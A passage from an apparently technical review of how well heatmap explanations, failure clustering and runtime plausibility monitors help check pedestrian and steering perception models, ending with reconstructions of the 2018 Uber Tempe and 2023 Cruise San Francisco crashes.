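| Extremal perturbation, a heatmap of the regions that best support the label | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most conspicuous object, made without the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The fourth row comes from a program that had no access to the network being explained, yet its maps were about as useful as the real heatmaps for everyday objects. Any help from Grad-CAM may therefore have come from showing participants where the object was, which doesn't explain anything about the network. Similar training images helped significantly more than Grad-CAM for everyday objects. For dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either similar training images or extremal perturbation than with the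 label and score alone.

The results are more favorable for unaltered photographs when weighted by how often each kind occurs in the full dataset. A program that accepted every label above a fixed confidence score was correct on 80.8% of everyday objects. People who saw the score reached 84.8%, and people who also had a heatmap reached up to 88.8%. For dog breeds, the program scored 81.1%, and people with scores or heatmaps did worse, at about 76%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that most people know everyday objects well but can't tell similar breeds apart.

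An engineer can probably improve on the detector's confidence score for a pedestrian in daylight, because that is an everyday object. But she may do no better than the dog-breed participants when she has to judge a dark shape at the edge of an unlit road.

The researchers compared how well each heatmap covered the object with how often people judged the image correctly. The correlation never exceeded 0.22, which gives little reason to expect people to make better decisions when a heatmap fits neatly over a pedestrian.

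### Confirmation bias and unearned trust

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favor evidence that fits what one already believes. An engineer sees a rectangle labeled "pedestrian" before looking at the heatmap, so a bright patch on a human figure seems to confirm the label. *HIVE* (2021) tested Grad-CAM and three other visual explanation methods on online workers, who generally believed a prediction was correct once they were given an explanation for it. *HIVE* links this to confirmation bias and warns that people will probably trust even incorrect explanations.

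Nguyen and colleagues also found that people given explanations accepted the network's labels more often, except for those shown the map made without the network. On the adversarial dog images, where every label was wrong, explanations tended to make people agree with the label. The heatmaps often marked a large part of the dog's body, which would look reasonable for either breed.

Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with fake reviews, in which highlighted words made people trust a model's predictions more, even when the highlights were random. They also describe a case in which heatmaps rightly reduced people's trust in a classifier, which had been trained to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. But the snow was an obvious cue in a task with only two classes. People who had no warning did not reliably reject the faulty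 networks when Adebayo's team planted less obvious cues.

Studies with driving images more often measure which explanation people prefer. *UniDrive* (2026) presents a model that describes risks in traffic scenes. In the study, 25 licensed drivers aged 20 to 32, recruited on a campus, compared its explanations with those of other models. They preferred UniDrive's more than 74% of the time on every criterion, and 82% of the time for trustworthiness. The researchers call this a crucial step towards trust between people and AI. But drivers could also have preferred a wrong explanation if it was persuasive, so the result doesn't show that they would notice when the model is mistaken.

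### How the drawing style changes the verdict

A saliency map is a grid of numbers that a program must turn into a picture before anyone can inspect it. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, studied how the style of the picture affects people's judgment. They drew Grad-CAM results as a heatmap with continuous colors, a set of contour lines, or a mask that shows only the regions above a threshold. Each of the 90 participants worked with one style. For each photograph, they saw nine versions of the map with different settings and selected those that captured the object well.

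When a map overlapped little with the object, the display style made little difference. As the overlap grew, people accepted more versions shown as heatmaps or contours than as masks. In the fitted model, raising the overlap score by 0.5 added about four accepted versions out of nine for heatmaps and contours, but only two for masks. One participant accepted six heatmap versions of a result for a polar bear, while another accepted three mask versions of the same result. The first seems to have ignored the fainter regions around the bear, which look as strong as the rest in a mask.

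People were also more willing to accept a map that covered too much than one that covered too little. This is a problem when looking for shortcuts. If a map highlights both a pedestrian and the crosswalk beneath her, the highlighted crosswalk should worry the engineer, because the detector may be relying on it. An inspector might be more bothered by a map that highlights only her shoes, even if the detector recognizes people well by their feet.

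A developer who puts heatmaps into a safety case should use the same color scale and threshold for every image, and fix them before anyone sees the results. Otherwise someone could make a map look more acceptable just by adjusting the colors.

### Can lay people stand in for engineers?

Most of these participants had never worked on a perception model. To see whether expertise helps, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the everyday-object task with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five who used Grad-CAM made the right decision 68.0% of the time, compared with 72.6% for lay participants. The six who used similar training images were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 76.1% for lay participants. The expert groups are too small to show that experts do worse with Grad-CAM, but there is no sign that knowing how it works helps people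 use it.

Professional experience doesn't seem to prevent unearned trust either. In another study that Alqaraawi and colleagues describe, primary care physicians used a system that helped diagnose balance disorders. Those who received the fuller explanations relied on it too much, even though they knew it could be wrong.

Engineers have advantages that the participants in these experiments lacked. Alqaraawi and colleagues kept their sessions under 40 minutes to avoid tiring people, whereas an engineer may work with the same detector for months. An engineer can also paint out the crosswalk and run the detector again, which no participant could do. The user studies are therefore better evidence about a reviewer who receives a folder of heatmaps than about a developer who investigates a suspicion. None of them tested safety engineers on a pedestrian detector, so any estimate of how well such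 engineers perform is partly guesswork.

### The arithmetic of inspection

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. An engineer who spends ten seconds on each frame needs 300 hours to look at them all, or seven and a half 40-hour weeks. If the vehicle has six cameras, she needs 1,800 hours to inspect one hour of driving.

An inspector will have to sample the frames. Suppose a fault shows in one frame in 10,000, and she notices it with probability d when she looks at a frame that shows it. As with rare cues in a sample of heatmaps, her chance of finding the fault at least once in n random frames is 1 − (1 − d/10,000)ⁿ.

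A perfect inspector (d = 1) who spends 83 minutes checking 500 frames has a 4.9% chance of noticing at least one fault. If she notices only half of the faults in the frames she checks, her chance is 2.5%. To have a 95% chance, the perfect inspector needs to check about 30,000 frames, which takes 83 hours.

False alarms add to the work. If the engineer also objects to 5% of the sound frames, she will flag about 25 of the 500, although the sample contains on average only 0.05 frames with the fault. Somebody then has to investigate about 25 frames that probably have nothing wrong with them.

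Playing the recording as a video is much faster than inspecting each frame, at least for output inspection. But a fault that affects one frame in 10,000 appears in about 11 frames per hour of recording, and if those frames are consecutive, it is on screen for about a third of a second. Inspecting one frame from each second of that hour would take ten hours. It would catch any fault that lasts a full second, but it would catch this one only about a third of the time.

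### Grouping failures before anyone looks

Developers have test images with known correct answers, so a program can pick out the ones the network got wrong, and people can inspect those instead of random frames. This may still leave thousands of images, many of which the network got wrong for the same reason.

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, developed a method called HUDD that sorts these failures into groups. They worked with IEE, a supplier of sensors that monitor the inside of cars. For every failed image, the program uses layer-wise relevance propagation to calculate a heatmap for each layer inside the network, scaled so that the values lie between 0 and 1. It then calculates how far apart the heatmaps of each pair of images a and b are:

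d(a, b) = √( Σᵢⱼ (Hₐ(i, j) − H_b(i, j))² )

Here Hₐ(i, j) is the relevance of one neuron for image a. If two heatmaps differ by 0.3 at one neuron and 0.4 at another, and agree everywhere else, their distance is 0.5. The program starts with each image in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. It picks the number of groups beyond which splitting would hardly make them more uniform. After doing this for every layer, it keeps the layer with the most compact groups.

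The engineer then looks at about five photographs from each group and works out what they have in common. She doesn't have to interpret any heatmaps, because only the program uses them. If the heatmaps are poor, the photographs in a group will probably have little in common, and she has a good chance of noticing that. She gets no such warning from a single unfaithful heatmap.

One network classified the direction of a driver's gaze. In some groups the pupil was barely visible, and in others the gaze was close to the boundary between two directions. In another group the drivers were looking straight ahead, a direction for which the network had no class. Looking at the photographs was enough to reveal this gap in the specification. For a network that estimated head position, two groups contained faces with visible white teeth, which did not appear in the training images.

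Fahmy and colleagues also used the groups to choose new images for retraining. The program selected unlabeled images whose heatmaps resembled those of a group, and people labeled them. For comparison, the team retrained each network with the same number of newly labeled images, chosen at random.

| Network | Failed images | Groups | Share to inspect | Accuracy before | After HUDD | After best random choice |
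|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 1.5% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.8% |
| Eyes open or closed | 506 | 14 | 13.8% | 88.0% | 94.4% | 92.3% |
| Head position | 1,580 | 17 | 5.4% | 44.1% | 68.1% | 66.7% |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 22.8% | 45.0% | 75.2% | 73.8% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 4.3% | 81.7% | 93.0% | 92.7% |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 8.4% | 84.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |

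The engineer spends much less time on inspection. For gaze direction, she looks at 80 images in about 13 minutes, whereas all 5,371 would take 15 hours. The benefit for retraining is modest, since random images produced most of the improvement. Five of the six networks process images of faces or eyes, so the results provide little evidence about street scenes.

### Heatmaps against ordinary image features

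The team had assumed that engineers could identify a common cause from five images. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (2022), from the same group, tested this with 19 doctoral students. Each student saw 5, 10 and 15 images from different groups of failures and chose the common feature from a list. With 5 images, 89% of the students were right, compared with 84% with 10 and 74% with 15. The drop from 89% to 74% is a difference of three students and is not statistically significant, but accuracy did not improve with more images.

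The students did much better than participants who had to predict a network's answers from heatmaps, but the tasks are very different. The students knew that the network had failed on every image, and they only had to find what the images shared. They also chose from a list, which made the task easier than it would be for an engineer who has to think of the cause herself.

In this second study, the program grouped images that looked alike. It compared them using features from a network trained on general photographs, rather than using heatmaps. For three in-car networks, the groups covered 92%, 64% and 80% of the conditions the researchers had identified in advance as risky, such as a head turned fully to one side. HUDD's groups covered 71%, 50% and 60%.

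Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) made a larger comparison, of 99 combinations of features and grouping methods, in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*. The networks they tested included two that process real road images, one for steering and one for locating cars. They made networks fail for known reasons, for example by adding noise, blur or darkness, and measured purity, the share of a group's images that failed for the same reason. Median purity was 65% for methods based on heatmaps or on a network trained to compress images, and 80% for methods that used general image features without further training.

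Attaoui and colleagues explain that a heatmap shows where the relevant pixels are, but blur and darkness affect every pixel. So two blurred images can end up in different groups because one has a shadow on the mouth and the other on the eyes.

Heatmaps did better on failures the researchers had not planted. For three in-car networks, one heatmap method produced the purest groups, at 92%, compared with 87% for the method the researchers recommend. But it covered 91% of the known causes, while the recommended method covered all of them. A safety engineer would probably accept slightly less pure groups to avoid missing a cause.

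The recommended method found 28 of the 29 planted causes but needed 174 groups of images, about six for each cause. The team estimates that the method saves 91% of the viewing, but this counts each group, played as an animation, as a single image. An engineer who looks at five images per group sees up to 870 of the 1,990 altered images and saves about 56% of the viewing.

The recommended method covered a cause 85% of the time when it accounted for less than 18% of the failures, and 100% of the time when it was more common. No method did well on causes that accounted for less than 5%. For example, if a detector misses 1,000 pedestrians and ten of them are in wheelchairs, the program may scatter those ten images across other groups, where the engineer is unlikely to see the connection.

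Sorting failures also requires test images on which the detector fails. If everyone in the test set is on a crosswalk, a detector that relies on the stripes may get every image right, leaving the engineer no failures to inspect. A program could also group the heatmaps of correct detections, much as Lapuschkin's team did when it found the blue strips around the aircraft. If the heatmaps are faithful, those that highlight the stripes might then form their own group.

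## Programs that check plausibility automatically

A program can check every frame as it arrives while the vehicle is moving, which is too fast for an inspector who spends ten seconds on each one. Someone must first turn human knowledge about roads and people into a calculation. The program may test the model's outputs against physical limits, look for representations of human body parts inside the network, or compare the current heatmap with heatmaps from normal driving. After an alarm, the vehicle might slow down, ignore a detection or ask a driver to take over, and each response is risky if the alarm is false. Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, note that reacting to an object that isn't there can cause a rear-end crash.

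### Rules on size, speed and continuity

If a pedestrian's detected position shifts by 5 meters in 0.1 seconds, the pedestrian would have to be moving at 50 meters per second, or 180 km/h. The fastest sprinters reach about 12 meters per second, so the program rejects the track (the sequence of positions it had assigned to one person).

The limit is harder to choose for less extreme cases. If each position can be off by half a meter, a person standing still may appear to move a full meter between two frames, which is an apparent speed of 10 meters per second. A limit of 5 meters per second would therefore produce false alarms, but a limit of 12 would accept any jump shorter than 1.2 meters. The program could instead compare positions one second apart, so that the same errors add at most 1 meter per second to the apparent speed, but this would delay the alarm by up to a second.

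A rejected track may still come from real people. For example, the software may have joined detections of two people standing 5 meters apart, so it is safer to keep both detections and start a new track for each. But the planner then loses the history it needs to predict where they are going. History was also lost in this way before the 2018 Uber crash.

These rules test only what the detector reports. If the detector misses the woman at the curb in every frame, the program has no position, speed or size to test, so it finds no violation.

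A second sensor can help because lidar or radar may return an echo from the curb where the camera model detects nothing. The benefit depends on what the program does when the sensors disagree. Keser and colleagues describe an earlier method that accepts an object only if two sensors agree on it. This rule can make the ride smoother by removing false detections, but it can also make the vehicle less safe. Suppose the camera misses 1% of pedestrians, the radar misses 5%, and their errors are independent. Requiring agreement raises the share of missed pedestrians to 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or about 6%. Accepting a pedestrian detected by either sensor lowers it to 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%, but lets through the false detections of both.

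### Checking a radar estimate against physics

A program can also calculate what a sensor should have measured if the model were right. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) does this for a network that estimates another car's position, size and heading from a single radar measurement. The heading matters most just before a possible crash. If it is wrong by 5°, the car will be about 1.7 meters to the side of its predicted position after driving 20 meters.

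The program starts with the network's predicted box and works out which sides of the car are visible to the radar. It divides the edges of the box into squares of 10 by 10 centimeters and predicts how many reflections each square should return and how strong they should be. It predicts extra reflections for squares on the wheels, because parts of a rolling tire move at speeds from zero to twice the car's, and the radar registers these as separate velocities.

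The program then compares the predicted and measured reflections by position, number and strength. For each of these it calculates a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the other. It scales the distances to lie between 0 and 1 and adds them up for each candidate rotation θ:

S(θ) = W_position(θ) + W_count(θ) + W_strength(θ)

It does this for 21 headings, from 10° on one side of the network's estimate to 10° on the other, and picks the one with the lowest total. In one frame, the network's estimate scored about 1.7 and the best heading was 6° away. The box rotated to that heading fitted the reflections visibly better.

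On 1,192 test frames, the check reduced the standard deviation of the heading error by about 19%, from 5.27° to 4.24°, and the share of frames with an error of at least 5° from 23.7% to 15.9%. But the physical model is fairly rough. When Engert and colleagues gave it the true headings in a separate set of frames, it changed them by 3.35° on average, close to the network's average error of 3.50° in the test frames. A disagreement between the physical model and the network therefore doesn't show which one is wrong.

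The program also scales its scores separately for each frame, so one of the 21 headings always gets the best score, even if the box contains no car. It can correct a heading but not reject a box, and it doesn't examine cars that the network missed. All the measurements came from one test car in an indoor hall with a stationary radar, so they are weak evidence of how the program would perform on a street with guardrails, parked vans and other moving cars.

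### Looking for legs inside the network

People would find it implausible for an image to show a leg but no person. A program can't easily check this, because a typical detector outputs people and cars but not legs. *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (Schwalbe, 2022) developed ways to read such concepts from a detector's intermediate layers without changing the detector. Engineers mark the legs in a modest number of images and train a very small model on the activations of one layer. At each position, this model computes a weighted sum of the layer's feature maps and converts it to a value between 0 and 1 for "leg".

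Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, turn the rule "heads and limbs belong to a person" into a formula. Let a be the degree to which position p shows a body part, and b the degree to which the detector reports a person at or near p. In one version, the rule is true to the degree

F(p) = min(1, 1 − a + b)

and the alarm value is 1 − F(p). If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, F is 0.2 and the alarm value is 0.8. If the detector finds the person and b rises to 0.95, F is 1 and the alarm value is 0. A rule that only accepted "true" or "false" would lose information here. With a cutoff of 0.5, for example, it would ignore a faint leg with a value of 0.45, which the formula turns into an alarm value of up to 0.45.

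The words "at or near" are necessary because the internal maps are coarse. The area marked as a leg can extend past the edge of the person's rectangle, which without "or near" would set off alarms all along the border. Schwalbe's team also averages neighboring alarm values to reduce the effect of a single noisy position.

Unlike a speed limit, this rule can expose a missed pedestrian, because detecting a leg without a person violates it. Schwalbe and colleagues report that one rule of this kind can reveal a substantial share of detection errors. The check takes almost no extra computation because it uses layer outputs the detector has already calculated. The program misses the error if the leg leaves no trace in those outputs, as can happen with dark trousers at night, because a is then close to 0 and F is 1.

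A detector that represents legs in an intermediate layer also doesn't necessarily use them to recognize people, and could depend on the crosswalk instead. Dreyer (2023), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection*, points out that activation maps do not indicate whether a feature was used or merely present in the input.

### A separate network that looks for body parts

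Keser's team, at the Technical University of Munich and the supplier Continental, put the concepts in a second, much smaller network. For each rectangle, the program cuts out that part of the image and converts it into a map of edges that changes little with lighting or color. The network's first stage then scores whether each of ten parts is present: head, arm, torso, leg and hand for people, and wheel, window, headlight, door and license plate for cars. The second stage classifies the object from these ten scores alone. If its answer differs from the detector's, the program raises an alarm, and an engineer can read the scores to find out why.

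On general photographs, the network correctly detected whether heads were present in 93.1% of cases and whether legs were present in 90.4%. It classified 87.4% of people and 90.3% of cars correctly. The edge map made the network slightly less accurate on clear images but much more robust. In artificial fog, it recognized 84.7% of people, compared with 34.6% for a version without the edge map. In artificial snow, it recognized only 65.4%.

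These figures suggest how difficult it is to keep false alarms down, though they are not alarm rates on the road. Suppose a detector reports 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 980 are real. If the checker recognizes 87.4% of the real ones, it wrongly rejects about 123. Even if it also rejects all 20 false detections, only 20 of its 143 alarms (14%) are correct. In snow it would reject about 339 real pedestrians. A vehicle that deleted every detection the checker rejected would be far more dangerous than one without a checker.

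The results improve when the checker has seen similar images. Keser and colleagues report that it found hallucinated objects in road images without retraining, and other false detections after training on a few examples. But the checker examines only the rectangles that the detector has drawn. Keser (2023), in *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception*, acknowledges that it therefore cannot find missed objects, and proposes building the check into the detector and, later, comparing the views of several vehicles.

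### Heatmaps as alarms

A program, rather than a person, can evaluate heatmaps. In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) trained NVIDIA's PilotNet to steer and produced a VisualBackProp heatmap for each road image. They then trained a second network of the same design to predict PilotNet's steering error from the heatmap alone. They counted errors of more than 5° as failures and compared this predictor with one trained on the camera images.

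| Steering wheel angle | Failures caught from heatmaps | Failures caught from camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30° to 60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60° to 90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps helped mainly on straight roads and gentle bends. Mohseni and colleagues call these results preliminary and report no false-alarm rate. Without that rate, the percentages are hard to judge, because a program that raised an alarm at every frame would catch 100% of failures.

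That predictor needs examples of the model's errors. In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) built a monitor that needs only data from normal driving. It calculates a SmoothGrad map for each frame and reduces the map to a single score. For the score, they tried the map's average brightness, its average change in brightness since the previous frame, and the error when a second network compresses and reconstructs it. The monitor fits a probability distribution to the scores from normal driving and sets the alarm threshold at a value that 95% of them do not exceed. On the road, it raises an alarm when the highest score in a one-second window exceeds this threshold.

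Stocco's team tested ThirdEye in a simulator, on a steering network trained to drive in sunshine. They collected 349 cases in which the car left the road because of unfamiliar weather, darkness, or the use of networks deliberately trained with faults such as wrong labels. ThirdEye used the change in brightness to predict 98% of these failures three seconds ahead. At the simulated speed of 30 mph, the car travels about 40 meters in that time, which would usually be enough to stop.

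However, only 44% of the monitor's alarms were correct, even in a test with hundreds of failures. The threshold allows alarms in 5% of normal one-second windows, or 180 false alarms per hour. If a car left the road once in 100 hours, the monitor would raise about 18,000 false alarms for each real one. Drivers would stop responding to the alarms, and a vehicle that braked at each one could hardly be used in traffic.

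An alarm also means only that the heatmap is unusual. The brightness scores don't record whether the bright regions lie on the road or in the bushes, so the program leaves out much of the human judgment it was supposed to replace.

### Comparison with uncertainty methods

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) later compared ThirdEye with methods that use no heatmaps. The most successful was an ensemble, in which several networks with the same design start training from different random parameters. The program measures how much their steering angles differ. If three networks return 1°, 2° and 3°, the standard deviation is 0.8°. If they return −6°, 2° and 10°, the average is still 2° but the standard deviation is 6.5°, which suggests the networks haven't learned what to do in this situation.

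The comparison used 265 failures from the same simulations. The second and third columns are averages over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead.

| Monitor | Failures caught | Alarms that were correct | Failures caught three seconds ahead | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% | 82% | 105 times as long as ensembles |
| SelfOracle, which measures how well a network can reconstruct the camera image | 79% | 60% | 64% | 12.8 ms |
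| Dropout, which runs one network 32 times with random parts switched off | 92% | 37% | 83% | 13.6 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% | 84% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% | 84% | 17.7 ms |

ThirdEye did worse here than in the original study, perhaps partly because Grewal and colleagues matched the time windows to the actual frame rate of each recording. At three seconds it caught almost as many failures as the ensembles, so its main disadvantage is the number of false alarms. It is also slow. Even if the factor of 105 refers to the five-network ensemble, ThirdEye needs about 0.26 seconds per image, in which time a camera running at 30 frames per second records about eight. The team ran all the methods on an ordinary processor, so a graphics chip would shorten these times.

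The ensemble had some advantages that may not carry over to a production vehicle. Each of these steering networks is only 4.7 megabytes, and running five copies of a large multi-camera model would take far more computation. The researchers also had to train new networks for the ensembles, whereas ThirdEye monitored the original ones. Still, the result weakens the case for heatmap alarms, because the simpler signal gave fewer false alarms with much less computation.

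### Predicting collisions from attribution

A newer study, *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses slower but more faithful maps to examine three end-to-end driving models: BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD. Each model plans a path from six camera images. The study's program divides all six images into regions and looks for a set of regions such that the planned path stays nearly the same when the model sees only these regions and changes a lot when they are missing.

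The program then describes the map with three numbers. Entropy measures how evenly the importance is spread over all the pixels. Spatial variance measures how far it is spread within each camera image. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly it is divided among the cameras:

G = Σ_c Σ_d |m_c − m_d| / (2C Σ_c m_c)

Here m_c is the total importance of camera c, and C is the number of cameras. With six cameras, G is 0 if all matter equally and 10/12, or about 0.83, if only one matters. Yang's team expected a planner that relies on a small area or a single camera to be more fragile.

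They combined the three numbers in a simple statistical model that predicts collisions. They measured its quality by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collision case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case without a collision. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The AUROC averaged 0.77 when they fitted and tested the model on the same scenes, which could have made the result too optimistic. When they fitted it on 80% of the scenes and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was still 0.763 for BridgeAD, 0.782 for UniAD and 0.779 for GenAD. The number and arrangement of objects in a scene gave only 0.55 to 0.61 in the same test, so the maps contain information about risk that a simple description of the scene lacks.

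A "collision" here means that the planned path overlaps a labeled object in recorded data, so no car hit anything and the model had no chance to correct its plan. An AUROC of 0.77 is also too low for an alarm. The team used the same three numbers to predict how far each planned path would deviate from the human driver's, then flagged the 10% of held-out cases it predicted to be riskiest. This caught 40% to 42% of the tenth of paths that deviated most, and roughly six in ten flags were wrong.

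The three numbers also don't show whether the planner relies on the right thing. If a child runs into the road, a good planner should depend heavily on one small part of the front image. A planner that depended as heavily on a billboard would get much the same entropy and Gini coefficient.

### Heatmap tests during development

Each map in that study took between 174 and 1,270 seconds, depending on the driving model, so Yang and colleagues rule out real-time use for now. Speed matters much less for checks before release. Processing 1,000 recorded scenes one at a time would take between two and 15 days, and several computers could share the work. False alarms also do less harm at that stage, because they waste an engineer's time instead of making a car brake. If she has time to review only a tenth of the scenes, a ranking whose top tenth contains four times as many bad paths as a random sample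 of the same size is very useful.

Schwalbe's team proposes similar uses for concept rules. A program can apply the rule "heads and limbs belong to a person" to a whole test set and pass the images with the lowest scores to an engineer. It can also average the scores to compare two networks, or two training sets for the same network. Stocco and colleagues describe a later version of the heatmap grouping that Fahmy's team used to sort failures. This version passes the inputs it finds to a program that searches for new test cases.

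A developer could also require new software to pass a heatmap test before release. For a fixed set of 1,000 images, the program would calculate the share of each heatmap's brightness that lies inside the marked pedestrian. If the average fell from 0.7 for the old detector to 0.4 for the new one, the program would block the release until someone had investigated. Such a test is useful for flagging changes that need investigation, but it has every weakness of the heatmap method. If developers keep choosing the version that scores highest, they may also select detectors that produce good-looking heatmaps instead of detectors that rely on the pedestrians in the images.

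If someone already suspects that the detector uses crosswalks as a shortcut for detecting pedestrians, the program can test this without a heatmap by erasing the crosswalk from the same 1,000 images and counting the pedestrians the detector no longer finds. Heatmap tests are more useful for finding candidate objects to erase.

### Does the checker share the model's blind spots?

A checker matters most in the scenes where the model fails, so its average performance can be misleading. If a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the checker flags 90% of those misses, one pedestrian in 10,000 goes undetected. But if most of the missed pedestrians wear dark clothing at night, and the checker flags only 20% of those cases, close to eight in 10,000 go undetected.

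In the retest by Grewal's team, the share of failures caught depended heavily on what the program checked. SelfOracle, which checks only the camera image, caught 95% of failures in extreme weather and darkness, when the image was unusual, but 57% when the weather was normal and the steering network was faulty. ThirdEye, which checks the network's heatmaps, caught 94% and 95% respectively. In one case from the original study, a faulty network drove straight on at a right-hand bend. ThirdEye's score rose a few seconds before the car left the road, while SelfOracle's rose only once the camera showed the view from off the road.

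However, ThirdEye learns what is normal from the model's own behavior. If a pedestrian detector has always relied on crosswalk stripes, ThirdEye treats heatmaps that highlight the stripes as normal. When the detector misses someone stepping out between parked cars, the heatmap may look like that of an empty road, and ThirdEye would then raise no alarm. An ensemble has a similar weakness, because five networks trained on the same pictures of crosswalks may all miss her, so their outputs would match.

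Keser's checker learned body parts from general photographs, so it is less likely to have picked up the same shortcut as the detector, but it can't find people the detector has not marked with a bounding box. The leg rule from Schwalbe's team can find them, but only if the detector's own layers respond to their legs. A separate radar or lidar depends on neither condition and is probably the most independent check available for a pedestrian in the dark, but it must be able to report a pedestrian the camera has missed.

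The simulator studies don't show how well monitors detect failures caused by shortcuts. The faulty networks in those studies had defects such as wrong training labels or a badly chosen learning rate, and drove off the road in ordinary sunshine. A network that has learned an effective shortcut drives well in ordinary conditions. A fair test would therefore plant a shortcut in the training data, as Adebayo's team did with hospital tags, and then count the alarms on scenes where the shortcut fails.

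## What crash investigations and road records show

An automated vehicle records its perception software's outputs as it drives. After a crash, investigators can replay them, much as an engineer does in output inspection, except that the investigators already know where to look. The two most detailed public replays are of crashes with pedestrians, in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

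On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber was driving itself when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator who was supposed to supervise the car had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, asked Uber for a playback of the sensor data and used it to reconstruct what the software had reported.

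| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later entries) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
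| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software did not correctly predict her path. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane was assigned the goal of continuing along it, while an "other" object had no goal. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the woman as if she had just appeared and was standing still. When a "vehicle" or "bicycle" label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane rather than cross the road.

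At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. Avoiding her would now have taken harder braking than the software allowed, so the software suppressed braking for one second, then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph. This last stage was a planning fault, since the software had correctly placed an object in the car's path. The earlier errors were a perception fault (the changing labels) and a prediction fault (the discarded positions).

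### Could a check have caught it?

One simple rule is that an object should not move if the software predicts it will stay still. Judging by the lane widths in the NTSB report, the woman walked about 30 feet in 5.6 seconds, or 1.6 meters per second. She therefore moved about 1.6 meters between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact, although the software predicted at both times that she would stay still. Half-meter errors in the measured positions could not explain that much movement, so the rule would have raised an alarm.

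The car was then about 80 meters away. Uber capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s² per second, and within these limits the car needed about 42 meters to stop. A rule against repeated label changes would have been triggered slightly later. Either rule would have required the software to keep its record of an object when the label changed, which it did not do.

Inspecting the model's output might also have exposed the fault. Uber's engineers regularly reviewed parts of their camera recordings, and the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Anyone who watched a replay with the labels drawn in would probably have noticed a label that changed several times in three seconds. But the replay would have had to show someone crossing outside a crosswalk, and a count after the crash found only 66 pedestrians a day on that stretch of road.

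The camera video alone would have been misleading. It shows the woman only from about two seconds before impact, more than three seconds after the radar first detected her. But investigators who visited the site at night found that visibility was considerably better than the video suggests.

Engineers had designed the rule that discarded earlier positions, so it could be found without a picture. A reviewer could have asked what would happen to an object whose label kept changing. A test could also have exposed the problem if it measured the right thing, but many common measures score each frame separately. In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025) cite the Tempe crash when they argue that tests should pay more attention to whether objects and their classes stay consistent over time.

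### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a pedestrian crossed the lane of a robotaxi operated by Cruise against the signal and stopped in the next lane. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which ran over her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published a technical review of the crash by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired.

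The robotaxi had tracked the pedestrian correctly for 35 seconds. After the Nissan hit her, the software labeled her a "pedestrian" only intermittently, and last did so 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The robotaxi began to brake only because its software detected that something occupied the space ahead. It slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before impact.

The software then classified the collision using the object's last tracked position. The woman was so close to the car that the lidar sensors used for this picked up only her raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to respond to side impacts by pulling over rather than making an emergency stop. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map had the wrong label for the lane's edge. The car stopped for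 less than a tenth of a second and then drove on at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath.

Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left-side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The robotaxi finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

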